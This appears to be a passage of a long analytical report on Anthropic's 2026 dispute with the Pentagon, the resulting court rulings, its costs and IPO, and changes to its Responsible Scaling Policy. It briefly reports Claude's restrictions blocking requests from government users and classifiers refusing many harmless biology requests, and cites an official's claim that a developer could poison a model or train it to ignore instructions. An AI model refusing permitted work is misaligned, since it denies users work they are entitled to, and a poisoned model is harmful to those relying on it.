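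Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two restrictions into its models, but the court treated the usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken the terms, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

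For most of 2025, the Pentagon showed no sign of objecting to these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems until xAI signed an agreement in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

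### Two refusals in 2025

Semafor reported in September 2025 that contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic had refused. It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost. The refusal matters mostly because it shows that Anthropic was applying its surveillance rule before the Pentagon dispute made the rule well known.

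The company also stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies that year. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it lost more than the Pentagon agreement could have brought in, though the figure is Anthropic's own and he did not give the period it covered. This refusal is weaker evidence of commitment because it also kept Claude away from competitors and suited a government that wanted to stay ahead of China in AI. Turning away law enforcement contractors offered Anthropic no such benefit in Washington.

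### "All lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put the same term into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, led the talks for the Pentagon. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that his financial disclosures listed stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

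The talks went badly early on. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael was outraged by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. In a court declaration, Michael described a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders indicated that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. The two accounts may well describe the same conversation. If Michael's version is right, Anthropic didn't regard the limits as absolute and would consider waiving them case by case.

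Over the next three months, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails by describing how Claude behaves, including its "failure modes", and wrote that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", according to The Next Web, and saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

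Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the military's partners or any other agency. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

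Amodei refused in a public statement two days later, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. He said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch if it wanted a different supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. Michael kept negotiating after the announcement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

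Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the recent talks had covered ways of serving the Pentagon "that adhere to our two narrow exceptions". Michael then announced on X that there was no active negotiation. The contract language that he and Amodei were discussing on 4 March isn't public, so "very close" could mean that the Pentagon was about to accept the limits in some form, or that Anthropic had softened them. Amodei's account supports the first reading, but he had just taken a public stand and was unlikely to reveal that he had softened it.

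### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. No text of its agreement is public, but Axios reported that xAI accepted "all lawful use" for its model, Grok, on classified systems. xAI also seemed more comfortable with weapons work than its rivals. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was bidding in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI was taking part only to translate voice commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

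OpenAI reached its own classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added stronger language on surveillance on 2 March. The table compares OpenAI's clauses with the terms Anthropic wanted.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", operational requirements and established safety protocols |
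| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Other automated decisions | No exception sought | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |
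| Technical control | None after delivery | Cloud only, with filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than Anthropic's because it forbids only what the law or the Pentagon's rules already forbid, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the clause. The published text only partly supports this, because it dates the directive on testing autonomous systems but not the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, single out the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which is also undated.

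OpenAI relies more on engineering, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That is a real obstacle, though a drone with a data link could presumably take instructions from a model in the cloud. OpenAI also has a fair point about enforcement, since it can watch for violations and Anthropic could not.

On surveillance, OpenAI's amended terms go further than Anthropic's in some ways. They prohibit the deliberate tracking of US persons even when it isn't on a mass scale, and they cover personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example of surveillance that the law still allows. But they apply only to intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Because the clause begins "Consistent with applicable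 laws", the Pentagon could argue that it adds nothing to those laws.

The Pentagon's reasons for giving OpenAI these words within days of punishing Anthropic are unclear. OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, which perhaps let officials say that no vendor had a veto. Personal hostility may also have played a part. Gizmodo quotes Michael calling Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex".

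OpenAI also has a founding mission to benefit humanity, and it claimed almost the same red lines as Anthropic, yet it signed. A broad purpose is therefore not enough to make a company refuse. Anthropic's rivals are an imperfect comparison, though, because Claude was already on classified systems under a policy that contained the limits, so Anthropic would plainly have been giving something up by accepting the new term. OpenAI was new to classified work and could present any restriction as a gain.

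No other large developer is known to have lost classified work over such limits. Google accepted even looser terms in April, and the Pentagon later signed classified agreements with seven companies but not Anthropic, according to a news summary in FeedBagel's *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*.

### The Pentagon's case

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Michael's argument that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how it uses AI. The argument is serious because Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can replace the politicians who command it but not Anthropic's directors. If every supplier added its own exceptions, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which lawful task. A vague word like "mass" could also lead to a dispute with a vendor in the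 middle of an operation. Michael's account of the 4 December meeting makes this worry more concrete, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait to reach a software company by phone.

Michael also doubted that the Pentagon could trust a model built by people who disagreed with it. Fortune (2026) reports that he told a podcast a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. Semafor quotes him as saying he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had Anthropic's "policy bias". Anthropic does train Claude to follow values the company chooses, so the concern is not absurd. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each model before using it, and the government eventually conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

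Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The executive had spoken to a software vendor, and the court record doesn't show what the question was. Before the government acted against Anthropic, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Suppliers often specify what their products are not fit for. A limit agreed in advance gives the supplier little veto power, because a customer who dislikes it can buy from someone else.

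That answer works better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei objected to some legal surveillance because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon could reply that Congress should decide when a law is out of date. But a company can decline to take part in something Congress permits, and the Pentagon can then stop buying from it. The ordinary solution was for them to part ways, which Amodei had repeatedly offered and the judge treated as plainly within the Pentagon's rights.

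### Reliability and rights

Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical for national defense, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. This limit could therefore lapse as the technology improves, although he also wanted human oversight and guardrails, which better accuracy alone would not provide.

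The customer wanted Claude as it was and was threatening Anthropic for withholding permission, so the reliability objection differed from the usual case of a product that isn't ready. A purely commercial company might have sold it and left the risk to the buyer. Anthropic's reputation could have suffered if Claude helped to kill the wrong people, but the threatened penalties were much more immediate.

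The surveillance limit was mostly meant to protect people's rights. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and warned that AI could assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life. That danger grows as models improve. He also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect too much by mistake, but he would presumably have objected even to a surveillance system that made no such mistakes.

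Neither limit appears in Anthropic's corporate purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The weapons limit follows from that purpose fairly easily, because it is hard to see how a company could responsibly let an unreliable system choose whom to kill. The surveillance limit is harder to derive because it protects Americans, while Anthropic supports using Claude for foreign intelligence, and a duty to humanity gives no obvious reason to distinguish people by nationality. Amodei's argument for the surveillance limit depended on a particular view of what governments may do to their own citizens.

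In court, Anthropic tied the limits more closely to its founding, arguing that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That claim comes from a declaration written for the lawsuit, after the government had punished the company, when Anthropic had good reason to stress its principles. In the emails the judge quoted, Amodei wrote about what Claude could safely do and what the law failed to cover.

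### Other motives for refusing

Michael gave a less flattering explanation, telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic had leaked the negotiations to help with "recruiting OpenAI's researchers" and "winning the consumer who's anti-Trump". Anthropic did win customers. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder, and Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300% higher than before.

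But Anthropic could not have counted on this when it refused. It already knew what Hegseth was threatening, and it expected several hundred million dollars of public sector revenue in 2026. The surveillance and weapons restrictions were also almost a year old. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to please Trump's opponents, it probably would not have let his administration use Claude for offensive cyber operations. Fortune reported that in early March the military was still using Anthropic's technology to help identify potential targets in the war with Iran.

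A memo that Amodei wrote to his staff on 27 February, and that leaked the following week, gives some insight into his motives. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity" instead of producing "safety theater" for employees, and that it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He evidently thought backing down would be dishonourable, and he wasn't fond of the administration. But the memo is less revealing than most internal documents, because he wrote it after the decision and, according to Semafor, it was bound to leak.

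If Anthropic had not objected to these uses, it would very probably have signed, as xAI did. It is harder to say whether Anthropic needed a written policy to refuse. In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he might have insisted on the same limits without the policy. The policy probably made his position firmer, because the limits already applied to the Pentagon's work and Anthropic could not accept the new term without publicly deleting a promise.

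There is therefore good evidence that a derived commitment constrained Anthropic, at least until the deadline. But if the unpublished draft from 4 March shows that Anthropic was ready to accept limits that only repeated existing law, the restraint lasted less than a week after the government started to punish the company.

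## What the refusal cost Anthropic

The government began punishing Anthropic on 27 February 2026, and the company was still fighting the penalties in court when it listed on the stock market almost nine months later. The losses that outsiders can verify are small for a company of its size. It risked much larger losses when it refused, and a judge's injunction probably prevented the worst of them.

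### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation allows the US government to keep a supplier's products out of defense contracts. Hegseth gave Anthropic this designation under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers sensitive military computer systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the law's definition of the risk, which is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. In 2012, Pentagon instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

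The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk, as given in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers "any person", not just an adversary, who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or control how it works. Under both laws, officials must find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second law also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent. Hegseth declared that the matter was urgent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

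The announcements of 27 February went much further than either law. President Trump's order covered every federal agency, and Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have barred an airline that flew troops for the Pentagon from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The formal designations of 3 March were narrower and applied to defense work.

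Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under the second law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had required disputes about that law to go straight there. It challenged the first designation and the two announcements before Rita Lin, a district judge in California.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the first designation and both announcements while the case continued. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of her order. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that the administration was complying and letting its employees and contractors keep using Claude.

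Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor in her final decision on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

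Lin relied heavily on what officials had written in finding that the government had retaliated. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who complained that the company had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the talks became public.

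She also thought the penalties were far too broad for their stated purpose. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would tamper with military models, it gained nothing when the Federal Housing Finance Agency stopped using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The second designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the first.

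The same panel upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump had appointed both.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, since the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority replied that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. In the majority's view, Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" and not merely a risk, though he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

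Katsas gave two practical examples. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform as needed. RedState, drawing on press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

These examples are weaker than they sound. The best-documented refusals, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the version built for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

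Mondaq reports that the majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic in advance as a harmless error. In the majority's view, Anthropic had received prompt notice of the decision and a fair opportunity to contest it afterwards.

The majority's interpretation has a reasonable textual basis, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. But almost every software company decides what its product will not do. If that counts as manipulation, the government could treat many honest suppliers as security risks. Mondaq's advice to contractors comes close to saying this, warning that ordinary safety training can qualify if it might deny the government something it needs. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words told "a different story" about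 the threats it had in mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". If so, she objected to the designation itself, not just to how Hegseth made it. She was not an obvious ally of Anthropic, since she had joined the other two judges in April when they declined to suspend the designation.

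The two courts' conclusions about the statutes are compatible because only the first law requires an adversary. This left Anthropic's California victory incomplete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also repeated its complaints about retaliation and the lack of notice. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026,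 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

That argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning, which could apply to any AI company that trains its models to refuse requests. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

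### Punishment for refusing or for speaking

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, which affects how much of the cost to attribute to the limits. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported regulating AI. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without the criticism.

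Michael's memo partly supports both findings. He wrote that the risk "increased when Anthropic insisted on terms of service" stricter than the law, before turning to the company's behaviour in the press. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic suffered these losses because it kept its limits. A company that refused quietly might have lost only its contract if Lin is right, and Anthropic's other losses came from explaining itself in public.

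On either account, the trouble started with the refusal. The D.C. Circuit's finding is unusually good evidence that the limits had an effect, because the judges ruled against Anthropic and had no reason to flatter it. The Pentagon would probably not have expelled the supplier of the first model on its classified systems over limits that changed nothing. But the judges were examining the Pentagon's motives, so they did not need to decide whether Anthropic refused because of its founding purpose, its written policy or its managers' convictions.

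The government told Lin that even if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it might still have secretly altered Claude to suit its own moral views. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by agreeing on 27 February. If so, refusing brought no additional penalties. But the government's argument looks like something lawyers devised later, since Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic the chance to avoid the penalties by agreeing, and xAI and OpenAI had no such trouble after they signed.

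### What Anthropic lost

The table separates losses that occurred from those that Anthropic forecast.

| Loss | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | Unknown part of a contract worth millions of dollars a year | The partner switched to a competing model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
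| Sales to defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | 50% to 100% of that revenue | Anthropic's forecast |
| Total revenue in 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic's forecast |

The agreement was worth up to $200 million and had already run for about eight months, so Anthropic presumably lost less than the full amount. It also lost some civilian business for a few weeks. Between 27 February and the injunction, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude or began to. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what it called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with the company, though they did not necessarily leave.

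The forecasts assumed that all of the government's measures would remain in force, but most did not. Anthropic had expected only several hundred million dollars from the public sector in 2026, so most of the "multiple billions" would probably have come from private companies that also work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's announcement threatened all of that business, and Lin's injunction protected the part unrelated to defense.

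Some press reports treat the forecast as a loss that has already happened. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that Anthropic says its exclusion caused billions of dollars in missed business, and notes that this is the company's own estimate, not damages set by a court. Anthropic may have better figures than it has published, but its numbers have varied. In March it told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

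The second designation still costs Anthropic some business with contractors. Mondaq says a contractor must remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer applies the order to a particular contract, and only from work on that contract. An aircraft maker might have to stop using Claude to design a fighter but could keep using it in its airliner division. But the contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it or its suppliers use Claude on the contract, and some contractors will surely decide it is simpler to buy from someone else. Nobody seems to have counted how many have done so.

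The government also kept using some of Anthropic's products. Several agencies were still discussing the company's new model, Mythos, in the summer, and by then the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix security flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

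### Growth and the public offering

Anthropic's revenue rose so quickly in 2026 that the lost contract is hardly visible in the totals. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* cites revenue figures from the company's prospectus of $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. By 31 October, Anthropic's run rate, the revenue it would earn in a year if recent business continued unchanged, was about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). That is about $222 million a day, more than the full value of the Pentagon agreement.

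Anthropic's growth does not show that the penalties were harmless. In court, the government cited news stories from April and June about that growth, but Lin gave them little weight because they came after her injunction had blocked most of the measures. Nobody knows how the company would have done if Amazon and Google, which both sell Claude through their clouds and hold Pentagon contracts, had been forced to choose between the two.

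The stock market listing followed on 19 November. Anthropic's pricing statement, which NDTV Profit quotes, lists 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion in total. About $79.4 billion of that was for the company, before fees, and the rest was for existing stockholders selling shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives a higher total because it includes $26 billion of shares placed with suppliers.

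Reports of Anthropic's valuation range from $1.1 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because they count different shares. Freedom Bunker puts the number outstanding after the offering at about 13.2 billion, which makes the company worth roughly $1.1 trillion at $83 per share. Adding employees' options and unvested shares, along with shares reserved for future grants, brings the total to about 18.1 billion shares and the value to $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) uses this higher figure. The $2 trillion headlines use the larger share count and the first trade's price of $111.50, but the stock ended the day at $97.17.

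Investors bought these shares eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. In May, two months after the designation, other investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a private funding round. Evidently these investors did not expect the dispute to do lasting damage to the business, or they thought its growth mattered far more.

The political risk remains. The day after the listing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the Pentagon needed, including weapons development. According to RedState's account of the ruling, however, Anthropic permitted weapons development for the military, so he may have been thinking of the stricter terms for commercial customers. The shares fell to within 50 cents of the offer price before trading opened that morning, but they had been sliding since the previous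 day, so his remarks may have had little to do with it. For a company that wants government business, a hostile official is a more immediate problem than the "existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about.

Michael's complaint is also evidence of how long the restraint lasted. The Pentagon was still objecting to Anthropic's terms in November, whatever Anthropic had offered in its unpublished draft of 4 March.

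### Whether the refusal paid for itself

Claude's rise in the App Store suggests that the refusal brought Anthropic some customers, at least for a while, but they probably account for little of the company's growth. Its revenue increased almost twelvefold in 2025, before most people had heard of the dispute, and NDTV Profit links the more recent growth to demand for Claude and its business products.

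It is even harder to tell whether the refusal attracted staff. Michael had accused Anthropic of using the dispute to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that some people Anthropic might like to hire admired the refusal. However, they signed in a personal capacity while still working for its competitors, and the brief is no evidence that any of them changed jobs. The refusal may have done more to keep Anthropic's existing staff. Many had joined a company that promised to be careful, and Google had recently lost researchers over its own military agreement.

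That last comparison is only suggestive, because Google's resignations came after Anthropic had made its decision. Still, Anthropic's managers must have known that giving in would upset some of their employees. If they thought a walkout was likely, they gave up less by refusing than one would judge from the contract and the threats alone.

The sacrifice was still real, because it should be judged by the loss Anthropic expected in February. Anthropic could not have known that a judge would block most of the penalties within a month, or that its revenue for the next six months would be more than three times the previous year's. Even $2 billion in lost sales would have equalled more than 40% of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic was prepared to risk that, and its later success is weak evidence that it had planned to profit from the refusal.

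Anthropic's success makes the case a poor guide to how other companies would fare if they refused. Private customers badly wanted Anthropic's product, and the part of the exclusion that survived in court affected only a small share of its sales. A start-up that sold mainly to the Pentagon could lose nearly everything under the same designation, even if it won every argument that Anthropic won in California.

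## Anthropic's withheld and delayed models, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, was supposed to keep the company from training or releasing a model it could not make safe. Anthropic delayed or withheld several models in 2025 and 2026, but the policy's central pledge can explain only some of these decisions, because the company dropped it in February 2026 and most of the delays came after that.

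### From capability finding to safeguard

Under the policy, Anthropic tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or copying itself onto other computers. The results determine the model's AI Safety Level (ASL), an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of American laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, an ASL-2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. Anthropic must protect an ASL-3 model better against theft and block its dangerous answers. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company must postpone the release or weaken the model.

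The policy delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Shortly before the launch, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models, but he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful". Although it was short, it is decent evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic, because the company waited for the tests to finish before releasing the model.

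In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, after tests suggested that it might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards.

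Those safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous content with programs called classifiers, which have to block many harmless requests in order to miss very few dangerous ones. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude is and that competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. He did not say how much business Anthropic loses as a result.

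The biological safeguards are probably the best evidence that the scaling policy changed what Anthropic sold. Anthropic wrote the rule 20 months before Opus 4, a test result triggered it, and some competitors chose differently. But Amodei's convictions and the fear of lawsuits may have been enough to produce the safeguards without the policy. Anthropic kept the safeguards after it weakened the policy, which suggests that its managers wanted them anyway.

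Anthropic kept one promise with Opus 4 but not another. In 2023 it had committed that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was approaching that level. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up copy of the policy that few people were likely to read.

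### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's most important promise in the 2023 policy was to stop training and not deploy a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic will delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

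Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy, as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, says that if one careful developer paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn voluntary policies like its own into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California and New York passed laws requiring them, but federal regulation had hardly progressed.

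In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for openly admitting that it wasn't going to keep its promises. But he argued that it had broken commitments that people had relied on, which would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later. If a lab will pause only when it would lose little by doing so, its promise gives competitors no reason to hold back too.

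The new policy does add some procedures. Anthropic will publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a report on the risks its models pose. In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz highlighted the requirement that the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sign off on big advances in capability. A trustee who objected to a model could resist it at that step. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, and Mowshowitz concluded that it was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

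The pledge did not bind people who arrived later. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and thinks making them so specific was a mistake. Pausing had also become much more expensive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it removed it, though it does not claim that one caused the other. As with Google's list of excluded applications, deleting the pledge suggests that managers expected it to start constraining them.

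Anthropic published the rewrite on the day that Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. That may be a coincidence, since the two disputes were about different promises. But Anthropic responded differently in each to the argument that acting alone is pointless. It refused the Pentagon even though OpenAI and xAI could supply the models instead, as they did, but it accepted that pausing alone would achieve nothing. The best defence is that the two promises had different purposes. A company that refuses to help with mass surveillance avoids being complicit in it, whatever its rivals do, while a pause is meant to make the world safer and may not do so if nobody else joins in.

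### Mythos Preview

When Anthropic published the rewrite, or soon afterwards, it was holding back a more capable model. According to Amodei, the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #163* that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws to break into computers almost anywhere.

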